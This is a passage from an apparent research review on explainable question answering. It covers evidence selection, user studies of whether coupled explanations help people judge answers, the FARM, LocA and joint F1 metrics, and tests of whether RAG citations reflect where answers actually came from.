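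Most of the gap must therefore come from somewhere else, and a rough calculation points to partial misses. If every question had exactly two gold facts, the recall figures would mean that both systems find both facts for about 73% of questions and only one for about 25%. Working back from the overall exact match, the joint model is right on about 46% of the partial misses and Select and Forget on about 36%. That accounts for some 2.6 of the 3.4 points. (Some questions have three or more gold facts, but allowing for them barely changes the result.)

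The same numbers show how good a selector would have to be. Let $s$ be the share of questions for which it finds all the gold facts, $a$ the accuracy on those questions, $b$ the accuracy on the rest, and $f$ the accuracy of a model that reads everything. Reading only the selection gives more right answers if

$$s\,a + (1 - s)\,b > f \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{f - b}{a - b}$$

For Select and Forget, $a$ is 50.4% and $b$ is about 35%. To match the joint model's $f$ of 49.5%, the selector would need to find all the gold facts for about 94% of questions instead of 73%. The required share is probably even higher, because the questions where it now misses gold facts are likely to be harder and would lower $a$.

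The gap can also be closed without a better selector. An answerer can do better when it has less to read, which raises $a$ relative to $f$, or it can get more out of each selected sentence. The later pipeline of Nishida and colleagues matched its joint model, so the loss is not inevitable.

### Sentences that depend on their surroundings

A correctly selected sentence may still be useless on its own. In experiments by Alkhaldi and colleagues, restricting the answerer to the selected facts lowered F1 by 2.4 points on bridge questions and 3.4 on comparison questions. In one of their comparison questions, the gold fact for Henri Leconte refers to him only as "he", but one example can't establish that pronouns cause the difference between the two question types.

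Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022), in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, address this by annotating the text before selecting from it. Their system works in three steps:

1. Without seeing the question, a model adds notes in brackets that say what each sentence refers to. In a passage about the myth of Eshmun, "the grieving goddess" becomes "the grieving goddess [Astarte]".
2. The model reads the question and the annotated passage, and picks out one continuous stretch of text.
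3. It answers from the question and that stretch alone.

They trained it on notes and selections written by PaLM, a much larger language model, and kept only the examples in which PaLM's answer was approximately right both when it used the whole passage and when it used only the selection. They tested it on SQuAD, whose questions are about single paragraphs, and on QuoRef, whose questions require working out who or what an expression refers to. The figures are F1 scores for the answers.

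| What the answerer reads | SQuAD | QuoRef |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| Selected text with notes | 91.7 | 74.5 |
| Selected text without notes | 91.7 | 58.9 |

On SQuAD, coupling lowers accuracy by about one point. On QuoRef, it lowers accuracy by 26.9 points without notes and 11.3 with them, so more than half of the loss came from missing references rather than the restriction itself. Much of the remaining loss comes from selections that don't contain the answer. For example, one question is about the country where Rakoto Frah's troupe won a gold medal, but the sentence about the medal doesn't include the country's name. A system that could select two separate sentences, as the HotpotQA models do, might avoid some of these failures.

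Because the model writes the notes before it sees the question, it can't use them to pass on the answer to that question. The selection in step 2 could still pass it on. A wrong note would also mislead the answerer, but the reader would see that note.

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the pipeline's answers with those of a model that read the whole passage. On QuoRef the two agreed on 74.2% of questions, and the whole-passage model's F1 was 91.5 on these and 69.4 on the others. A developer can show the pipeline's answer and explanation without losing accuracy when the two agree, but otherwise has to choose between a more accurate answer and an explained one, or warn the user.

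### Right answers that nobody could have checked

Some of the answers lost to coupling may be of little use to a user who wants to verify them. *Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence for this from HotpotQA. It compares a pipeline that answers from extracted sentences with one that writes a short summary, such as "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in The Golden Compass", and answers from that. The same small language model, fine-tuned on HotpotQA, gives the answers in both pipelines.

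Selection improved the answers here. The answerer's F1 was 64.2 with full paragraphs, 69.4 with extracted sentences and 67.6 with summaries. The summaries were about a third as long as the extracts, and using them instead seems to have lowered F1 by 1.8 points.

Crowd workers then judged, for 200 questions per system, whether the explanation alone was sufficient to answer the question.

| Explanation and answer | Extracted sentences | Summaries |
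|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, answer right | 124 | 128 |
| Sufficient, answer wrong | 16 | 17 |
| Insufficient, answer right | 27 | 17 |
| Insufficient, answer wrong | 33 | 38 |

Compared with the longer extracts, the summaries led to ten fewer right answers from insufficient explanations and four more from sufficient ones. Inoue and colleagues suspect that the extracts contain irrelevant cues that let the answerer take shortcuts. When they gave credit only for answers with a sufficient explanation, the summaries scored 63.7 and the extracts 60.5. With 200 questions, the gain of four could be chance, but the drop of ten is larger.

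The estimate for Select and Forget supports the same conclusion. The joint model's advantage comes mostly from questions for which its explanation lacks a gold fact. It answers more of these questions correctly, but the user often can't confirm the answer from the explanation she sees. Losing these correct answers matters to someone who only wants the answer, but much less to someone who will act on an answer only after checking it.

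Training rewards the summariser when its text contains the gold answer, which encourages it to work out the answer itself and state it, as sceptics of selection fear. The summariser can also make up facts. Among 30 insufficient summaries that Inoue and colleagues inspected, one gave the wrong release year for a game. An extracted sentence would have contained that error only if the source did.

### Selected and full text in language models

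Newer language models can read far more text at once than the 2020 systems, but more text means more distraction. *PRISM*, by Nahid and Rafiei (2025), uses GPT-4o to select the evidence. It first splits the question into smaller ones. A selector then keeps only directly relevant text, and an "adder" searches the rest for anything missing. After three rounds of this, GPT-4o answers from the selected text alone. The figures come from samples of 500 questions per dataset and are F1 scores, except for MultiHop-RAG, where they are accuracy.

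| Dataset | Full text | Selected evidence | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 58.3 | 67.0 | 77.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.1 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| MuSiQue | 29.4 | 41.8 | 50.9 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 44.4 | 49.2 | 57.0 |

Selection helped on all four datasets, although on HotpotQA it found only 75.5% of the gold sentences, fewer than the joint model of 2019. The benefit seems to come from removing distractions, since F1 fell to 61.2 when GPT-4o read the whole passages around the selected evidence. Nahid and Rafiei also checked 100 HotpotQA answers by hand and found that the share unsupported by the supplied text fell from 37% with the full text to 24% with the selection.

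The selected evidence does not account for every answer, however. When the selection missed some of the gold evidence, GPT-4o still answered 42.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly. Nahid and Rafiei attribute this to redundant evidence, but the model may also have remembered some answers from training. The method also takes a lot of computation, using eight model calls and about 14,000 tokens per question to filter a text of roughly 1,200 words.

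Distraction can be a serious problem even in short texts. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's exact match on 200 HotpotQA questions fell from 57.5% to 30.5% as the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On SQuAD, where one passage is enough to answer a question, exact match fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%.

Other recent work finds that selection costs accuracy. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gave five open models the same questions with no text, the full text, retrieved text or only the gold evidence. On 200 HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 24.1 with no text, 59.0 with retrieved text, 73.3 with the full text and 76.7 with the gold evidence. To compare these, Xia calculates how much of the benefit of the gold evidence a condition $c$ recovers:

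$$\frac{S_c - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{gold}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

where $S$ is the score. Applied to these averages, the full text recovers 94% of the benefit and the retrieved text 66%. (This also casts some doubt on the size of PRISM's gain. The samples and scoring differ, but 58.3 is a low full-text score for GPT-4o if a much smaller model can reach 73.3.)

The retrieved text was the three chunks that best matched the words of the question. This is a poor way to find the second fact in a chain because, for example, the sentence that gives the Kalahari's area might not mention Ghanzi. Stronger retrievers narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

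The result was the opposite on artificial texts of up to 16,000 tokens, where the evidence was easier to retrieve. Qwen2.5-14B scored 97.5 with retrieved text and 53.8 with the full text. In a related test, the model recovered nearly all of the benefit from full texts of 4,000 tokens but only 16% from those of 32,000.

Selection is still a problem for more capable models. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, asked questions about one research paper among eleven. GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 with all eleven papers and at most 0.54 with retrieved paragraphs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 and 0.57. With only 38 answerable questions, each difference amounts to about five answers, but all five models did better with the full text.

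In a second test, on news articles, each question required two to four facts. The ten best-matching chunks contained at least one of the required facts for 82% of questions, but contained every required fact for only 19%. In the inequality above, $s$ would be 0.19, and an answerer would have to gain a lot from the shorter text to make up for that.

Differences in the selector therefore explain much of the disagreement. In PRISM, a language model reads all the candidates before choosing, while the retrievers compare each chunk with the question and never connect one chunk to another. PRISM's design loses the least accuracy, and reading all the candidates improves its selection. But it also leaves the design most open to the sceptics' objection that a selector can convey the answer through what it selects.

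The same caution applies to the scores with gold evidence. In the experiments of Inoue and colleagues, Nahid and Rafiei, and Xia, models scored higher with gold evidence than with the full text, which suggests that reading less need not lower accuracy if the right sentences are selected. But annotators chose those sentences knowing the answer, and removing the rest of the text also removes most of the wrong candidate answers, which makes shortcuts easier.

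A developer can also leave the full text readable and ask the model to cite its evidence. Banerjee and colleagues had models list the numbers of the supporting lines before giving the answer. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, this raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points, but the open model GPT-OSS-120B did not benefit. Looking for the lines may help a model find the relevant facts, but as with the tags of Alkhaldi and colleagues, the answer can still come from a line the model didn't list.

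## Whether coupled explanations help people judge answers

Coupling is meant to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. FARM and LocA don't measure whether it does, because neither involves a reader. In 2020, Schuff and colleagues tested this effect by having people judge the answers of the joint model and of systems with each remedy.

### The 2020 user study

The study had 40 participants and tested four systems: the joint model, the same model with the regulariser, Select and Forget, and the gold answers with their gold facts. It did not test the two remedies combined. Each participant saw only one system, so each system had about ten participants. All participants saw the same 25 questions from the HotpotQA development set, in random order. For each question, they read the system's answer and explanation and decided whether the answer was correct.

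Schuff and colleagues dropped the 12.1% of responses that took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes, or where the participant already knew the answer. The table compares the two remedies with the plain joint model.

| Change from the joint model | Regulariser | Select and Forget |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | +10.79 | +9.17 |
| Wrong answers accepted | −6.43 | −9.25 |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | −4.36 | +0.08 |

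The paper gives its figures as percentages, which could mean percentage points or relative changes. One can check this with its figures for overestimation, which is the share of answers that participants accept minus the share that are right. Let $FP$ be the share of all judgements that accept a wrong answer, and $FN$ the share that reject a right one. Then

$$\text{correct} = 1 - FP - FN \qquad \text{overestimation} = FP - FN$$

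The published overestimation values show that the $FP$ and $FN$ figures are percentage points of all judgements. On that reading, Select and Forget's 9.25 decrease in $FP$ and 0.08 increase in $FN$ should lower overestimation by 9.33. The published value falls by exactly that amount, from 2.93 for the joint model to −6.40. For the regulariser, the expected fall is 2.07 and the published one is 2.06, from 2.93 to 0.87.

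Both remedies led participants to accept fewer wrong answers, which accounted for the whole gain with Select and Forget. With the regulariser, participants also rejected fewer right answers.

Select and Forget's −6.40 means that its participants underestimated its accuracy, and by more than the joint model's participants overestimated that model's accuracy. Overestimation subtracts the right answers people reject from the wrong answers they accept, so a score further from zero does not necessarily mean more errors. A reader who accepts five wrong answers and rejects five right ones has an overestimation of zero, despite misjudging 10 of 25 answers. Select and Forget's participants made fewer errors in total, and they rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. Schuff and colleagues note that this can be preferable in a high-risk setting such as medicine.

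### How far to trust the gains

Schuff and colleagues report no significance tests, and neither does Schuff in the 2024 re-analysis of the same data, so the uncertainty can only be estimated roughly here. Each participant contributed about 22 usable judgements. If about three quarters of these were correct, the difference between two groups of ten people would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points from chance alone. The gains in correct judgements are a little more than twice that. But some people are better judges than others, which increases the uncertainty, so the gains are only suggestive.

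The small number of questions is a bigger problem. A gain of 10.8 points is equivalent to fewer than three of the 25 questions. If the systems gave much the same output on most questions, the few remaining questions could account for the entire difference. More participants wouldn't help, since they would be judging the same 25 outputs.

The number of accepted wrong answers also depends on how many wrong answers a system gives. Select and Forget is less accurate than the joint model on the full development set, so its participants should have seen more wrong answers, which would make the drop more impressive. But in a sample of 25, the joint model could easily have given more wrong answers.

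The regularised model's longer explanations may also have helped by giving participants more text to check. Select and Forget does not have this advantage, so its gain is better evidence that coupling helps. Participants who used it were also 4.2 seconds faster per question on average, according to Schuff.

The master's thesis behind the study, *Explainable question answering beyond F1*, adds that people rated the regularised model as more helpful than the gold condition and were more certain of their judgements with it. This is surprising because the gold answers are always right. Readers may find a few extra sentences reassuring.

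### Whether FARM and LocA predict behaviour better than F1

Schuff and colleagues also conclude that their scores predict human behaviour better than F1 does. To test this, they ranked the systems by ten human measures, such as correct judgements and completion time, and by 19 automatic scores. They then marked every pair of rankings that matched exactly or were exactly reversed.

The comparison covers only three systems and excludes the gold condition. Schuff describes it as covering all four, but it can't, because one of the reported matches is between answer F1 and accepted wrong answers. The gold condition has the highest possible F1 and no wrong answers to accept, so those two rankings could not match if it were included. Two unrelated rankings of three items have a one in six chance of matching and the same chance of being reversed. A third of the 190 pairs should therefore match or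 reverse exactly by chance, and 62 of them (33%) do.

The number of perfect pairs contains no information. Two rankings of three systems are either identical or exactly reversed whenever the same system is in the middle of both. Select and Forget is in the middle on five of the ten human measures, the regularised model on three and the plain joint model on two. Any automatic score also has one of these systems in the middle, so it would form five, three or two perfect pairs whatever it measured.

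The regularised model comes in the middle on both FARM(4) and LocA. Each score therefore matches the order of the models on three heavily overlapping measures: accepted wrong answers, overestimation, and the share of accepted answers that are right. Neither score matches the order for correct judgements, where the regularised model came first.

That leaves the direction of the relations. Joint F1 ranks the three systems in the reverse order of correct judgements, while all the relations of FARM and LocA go in the desired direction. But both patterns come from the single observation that the plain joint model has the highest joint F1 and the weakest coupling, and the participants who saw its answers judged them least accurately.

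The correlation coefficients are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from only three systems. Correct judgements have a correlation of 0.92 with LocA and −0.97 with joint F1, but with three points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities have a correlation beyond ±0.92 about a quarter of the time.

### A larger study with fifteen systems

For *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff and colleagues recruited 75 crowdworkers in the United States to rate fifteen systems, with five people per system. Ten were real systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard. The other five were artificial and combined gold or random answers with gold facts, random facts or every sentence in the text. Each person rated one system's output on 25 questions drawn from a pool of 100.

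For each question, people rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct (utility) and whether it helped them understand how the model came up with it (consistency). They also judged the answer. At the end, they filled in a standard usability questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, and rated their mental effort. The table shows the average ratings for the artificial systems and some of the real ones.

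| System | Usability | Consistency | Utility | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers, gold facts | 83.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Gold answers, all sentences | 85.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 75 |
| Gold answers, random facts | 15.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 44 |
| Random answers, gold facts | 20.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 44 |
| Random answers, random facts | 23.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 49 |
| FE2H on ALBERT (best joint F1 of the ten) | 97.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 82 |
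| S2G-large | 88.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 51 |
| Pipeline of Nishida and colleagues | 83.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 118 |

People rated the system with random answers and gold facts high for utility but very low for consistency. They could use the facts to see that an answer was wrong, but not to see how the system had reached it. Readers evidently distinguish between facts that help them check an answer and facts that explain it. An explanation can reveal a wrong answer without being coupled to it, as the gold facts did in the Ghanzi example. However, random answers are easy to reject, so plausible wrong answers would be a harder test.

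The facts also affected whether people accepted right answers. The gold answers received an average correctness rating of 2.0, the maximum, with gold facts. With all sentences the rating was 1.8, and with random facts it was 1.7. (Comparisons with the real systems are less safe. AMGN, a system with the second-best joint F1 of the ten, has a rating of 0.9, below the 1.0 for random answers. The likeliest reason is that the ratings for some systems use a different coding.)

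Schuff and colleagues report that people found the gold answers more usable with every sentence listed than with only the gold facts. They take this as a sign that readers' needs differ from what the dataset assumes. The evidence for that is thin, because the difference is 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, with five people per system. The same people also rated the full text lower on consistency and utility, and needed almost twice as long per question with it.

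Nishida and colleagues' pipeline, in which the answerer reads only the listed sentences, ranked 63rd on the leaderboard, but its utility rating of 6.3 tied for the highest. Its readers were the slowest, averaging 118 seconds per question, perhaps because it lists more sentences than it needs. One slow reader out of five could also have raised the average considerably.

### What the factor analysis shows about LocA

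Schuff and colleagues used factor analysis to see which automatic scores go with which ratings. Factor analysis assumes that many measurements rise and fall together because they depend on a few hidden quantities, called factors, and it estimates these factors from the correlations between the measurements. For example, a pupil's marks in algebra and geometry might both reflect a general ability in mathematics. A measurement's loading is its correlation with a factor.

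The analysis produced four factors:

- The first contains the scores for answers, together with people's ratings of whether the answers were correct.
- The second contains the scores for supporting facts, along with joint F1, which has a loading of 0.55.
- The third contains the ratings of consistency (0.79), usability (0.74) and utility (0.63). LocA is also here, with a loading of 0.56, as are joint recall (0.64) and joint precision (0.53).
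- The fourth contains the two measures of length, in sentences and in words.

Schuff and colleagues conclude that LocA, joint recall and joint precision may capture how people perceive explanations better than joint F1 does. But joint F1 combines joint precision and joint recall, so it would be odd if both were related to the ratings and joint F1 were not. The published table lists each score under only one factor. A loading of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of a score's variance, so the score could have a second loading almost as large on a factor it isn't listed under.

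The direct correlations resolve the question in favour of joint F1. They use Kendall's τ, which compares how the score and the rating order every possible pair of cases. It is 1 if the orders always match, −1 if they are always opposite, and about 0 if the score and the rating are unrelated.

| Rating | Joint F1 | LocA |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Consistency | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Answer correctness | 0.52 | 0.38 |
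| Utility | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Low mental effort | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Short completion time | 0.00 | −0.12 |

Joint F1 has a higher correlation than LocA with every rating. LocA's correlation with utility, the rating closest to the purpose of an explanation, isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Some of LocA's weakness may come from the string-matching version, the only one available here. S2G-large scored very low, probably because of formatting, yet people found it the third most usable of the ten real systems. Nishida and colleagues' pipeline is strictly coupled but scored 0.77, lower than six other real systems.

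Without S2G-large, joint F1 still agrees with the usability ratings slightly better than LocA does, but much of the gap was due to that one system. Nine of the real systems have both scores, which makes 36 pairs. Based on the published averages, joint F1 puts 25 pairs in the same order as the usability ratings and 5 in the opposite order, with 6 ties. LocA puts 20 in the same order and 10 in the opposite order. Without S2G-large, the counts are 20 and 2 for joint F1, and 18 and 4 for LocA.

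So the larger study doesn't support the claim that LocA predicts human responses better than joint F1. It doesn't quite contradict the 2020 study either, because that study counted how often people judged answers correctly, whereas the larger one mostly collected their opinions. People may well give higher ratings to a system that is right more often, which would favour joint F1. The larger study doesn't include FARM, because it can't be computed from the systems' outputs alone.

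### Whether joint F1 is wearing out

Schuff and colleagues also tracked how the correlations changed over time, using a 12-month window of submitted systems that they moved forward from 2019 to early 2022. The correlation between joint F1 and the ratings fell from moderately positive to low, and in some cases became negative. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

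That may be right, but ten systems spread over three years leave only a few per window, each with five raters. The raters also disagreed a lot, with agreement of 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. And if later systems were all good and had similar scores, the correlation would fall even if joint F1 were as valid as before, because noise in the ratings can easily hide small differences. A fair test would have new raters compare old and new systems side by side.

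Other studies have also found that automatic scores correlate only weakly with human ratings. Schuff and colleagues cite work by Kayser and colleagues on written explanations for questions about images, where the best of ten automatic scores had a correlation of 0.29 with human ratings. In a study by Clinciu and colleagues, the best of eleven automatic scores reached 0.39, while human ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

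Schuff and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures without averaging them. They propose ranking systems in tiers, called Pareto fronts. A system belongs to the first tier if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Removing the first tier and repeating the procedure gives the second. With six human ratings, however, eight of the fifteen systems are in the first tier, including the one that gives random answers with gold facts. The method avoids arbitrary weights, but it puts too many systems in the first tier to be much help in choosing one.

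### How often shown evidence exposes a wrong answer

Neither study had a condition without explanations, so we can't tell from them whether any explanation is better than none. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) included one in *QED*. They gave 354 raters questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, each with a Wikipedia passage and a highlighted answer. Half of the 100 answers were wrong guesses by a strong model of the time, and the other half were right answers that the same model had been unsure about. The raters knew that about half were wrong.

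One group saw the passage with only the answer highlighted. A second group also had the sentence containing the answer highlighted. The third group got a full QED explanation, which adds links between phrases in the question and phrases in the passage that refer to the same thing. For example, it might link "university of michigan stadium" in the question to "its" in the sentence "Its official capacity is 107,601". The figures are percentages of correct judgements.

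| What the raters saw | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.5 | 90.4 | 44.6 (calculated) |
| Answer and its sentence | 69.7 | 92.4 | 47.1 |
| Full explanation | 70.2 | 90.6 | 49.7 |

The full explanation helped people catch about 5 more wrong answers in every 100. This effect is statistically significant (p = 0.015) in a regression that allows for differences between raters and between questions. The effect of highlighting only the sentence is weaker and less certain (p = 0.08). In the regression, people judged right answers significantly less accurately with full explanations, although the raw percentages barely differ.

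Most of the gain came from highlighting the sentence, which raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The links added another 0.5 points. They mainly made people more sceptical, so people rejected more of the wrong answers and also slightly more of the right ones.

Lamm and colleagues tested explanations under favourable conditions. They wrote the explanations by hand, to imitate a model that reasons in this way, and told the raters that the system had used the highlighted information. The raters still accepted half of the wrong answers. Across all groups, they accepted about 71% of answers despite knowing that only about half were right. One crowdworker in the larger HotpotQA study took the opposite approach: "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." An explanation that lacks the decisive sentence will make a reader like that doubt the answer, but may not bother one who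 accepts answers by default.

The benefit shrinks further when a system is usually right. Suppose it answers 90% of questions correctly and readers behave as they did in this study. With only the answer marked, 6.4% of the answers they accept would be wrong, compared with 5.8% with a full explanation. Readers given the explanation would also reject more than 8 right answers in every 100 they judged. They would judge 86.5% of answers correctly, fewer than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. Checking is still worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. The calculation assumes that people would be just as suspicious of a better system, but in practice they would probably check less.

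People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to whether it helps them. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) in which participants trusted one of two decision aids more and rated it as more helpful, but made significantly better decisions with the other. The ratings in the larger HotpotQA study, including the high ones for usability, could be misleading in the same way. Finding out whether coupling helps requires counting how many wrong answers people accept, as the 2020 study did, but with more questions and a group that sees no explanation.

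## Whether language models answer from the evidence they cite

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation. A search tool fetches documents related to the question, and a language model reads them and writes an answer with citations, usually bracketed numbers after each sentence.

These citations serve the same purpose as supporting facts, and an answer can likewise depend on something other than what the model cites. The model reads every fetched document, so its answer may come from one it doesn't cite. A language model can also answer from what it learned in training, so hiding the unselected sentences no longer restricts the answer to the selected text. The answer is still a function of the question and the selected text, as the first view requires, but a fact missing from that text may be stored in the model's weights, where a reader can't see it.

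### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate two properties that earlier work had often confused. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document had a causal effect on the statement. (This is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of the word. If a model misreads a document and cites it, the citation shows where the mistake came from, but it isn't faithful here because the document doesn't support the statement.)

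Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model answered from memory and then looked for a supporting document, Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which one happened. Some systems post-rationalise by design, because they write the whole answer before searching for sources.

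### Planting words to see whether the citation moves

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation by adding irrelevant text. If a citation reflects where the answer came from, such text shouldn't change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They copied a short phrase from one of its answers, appended it to another document and ran the model again.

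Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the doctored document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else. Without a baseline, these rates don't show how many of the citations the planted phrase caused.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model.

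1. The model reads a question and five passages and writes an answer in which every sentence ends with exactly one citation.
2. A program takes the four consecutive words with the most characters from one of these sentences. It appends them to a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence. The passage that the model did cite stays in place.
3. The model answers again with the same prompt. It always picks the most probable next word, so chance plays no part.
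4. The program finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and checks whether it now cites the doctored passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited a passage about him. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

The control removes the planted words and counts how often the model cites the same passage anyway. The effect of planting is the difference:

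$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

In the main version of the test, the second term is always zero, because without the four words the input is the original one, and the program chose a passage that the model had not cited there. The control matters more when the words go into a passage that the model already cites for another sentence. The model cites such a passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after planting and 100% of the time without planting, so the planted words do not explain the high citation rate.

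Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All three are versions of the same Qwen model, trained by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards final answers that match a reference. The table gives the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved to the doctored passage. In the last column, the doctored passage came from a different question, and the control percentage has been subtracted.

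| Dataset | Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search | Qwen, unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 2.1 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as about one unfaithful citation in seven on questions about Wikipedia. That rate fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is about one in 11 on QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, and about one in 35 on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages.

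### What the planted words can prove

The test shows that these citations respond to matching words, but it is weaker evidence about where the answers came from. In the Ledger example, the first answer cited the right passage and may well have used it. The 14% is therefore the share of citations that change when four words are copied, which may differ from the share that point to an unused source in ordinary use. An unchanged citation is also weak evidence, because a model that remembers the answer could cite the right passage both times.

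Some of the moves may be legitimate. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages come from the same article, so the doctored passage may have supported the sentence even before the planting. The unrelated passages in the last column avoid this problem, and the rates there are roughly a quarter to a half lower. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that moves could also be legitimate because the prompt requires the model to answer only from the passages, and the doctored passage does contain the words after planting. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result.

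A control whose result is zero by definition can't show what other edits would do. Appending four unrelated words to the same passage would be more informative, because any change to the input might reverse a close choice between two relevant passages.

### Training for right answers

None of the three agents cited clearly better than the model it came from. The differences ranged from 1.6 points better to 4.3 points worse. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3.0 points worse. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement.

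The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the reward depends on the answer (and, for R-Search, on steps of the search) but never on the citations. The format was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches but here got five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. Khan and Bhuyan had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of further training.

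*Compiled Memory* adds lessons from past mistakes to a model's instructions and tests the method on HotpotQA. When the lessons covered only answers, GPT-4o's answer F1 rose by 1.28 points and its fact F1 by 2.35, according to the paper's figures, although its text describes a fall in fact F1. When the lessons also covered facts, answer F1 rose by 1.21 points and fact F1 by 3.17. By these figures, fact selection improved in both cases, but more with the second set of lessons.

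The same instructions raised the fact F1 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.37 points but barely changed its answers. This suggests that listing the annotators' facts and answering correctly are partly separate skills.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the process that produces a citation. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contains the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same structure. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured how far each copy changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. For example, if this preference is 4 with the right document, −4 with the wrong one and −2 after a copy, the copy has recovered a quarter of the difference.

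The process seems to start by matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and information about it then reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activation at that one word between runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting just one of them could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but none could produce it alone.

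The activation at the answer was not among the strongest influences. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide to cite by a shallow rule that runs alongside answering. In support of this, strengthening the components they had found restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. On HotpotQA, however, it also raised the share of right answers from 55% to 64%, so the components probably do more than add citations. The study did not trace how the model produces its answers, so it is unknown how much citing and answering overlap.

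If models choose citations by matching names, that would explain why a few planted words can attract a citation. But the two studies used different models, so this connection is only a plausible guess.

### Answers recalled from training

Finding out where an answer came from requires changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) pick a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, often a year. They replace it with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the Kalahari's area is changed from 900,000 to 600,000 square kilometres, for example, a model that still answers 900,000 has used its memory, while one that answers 600,000 has used the passages. They discard answers that contain neither number, and normally those that contain both.

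The table shows the results for factual questions from a dataset called ASQA. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

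The models with at least three billion parameters cited a passage about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the text. The larger Qwen models also answered from memory more often than the smaller ones. The models tested were all fairly small open models, so it is uncertain whether this trend continues in the largest models.

How often a model answers from memory depends on how the passage is edited. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 4.6% of cases when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off, apparently because it relies more on memory when the passage is less plausible. An earlier version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, so the right year could still appear in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates.

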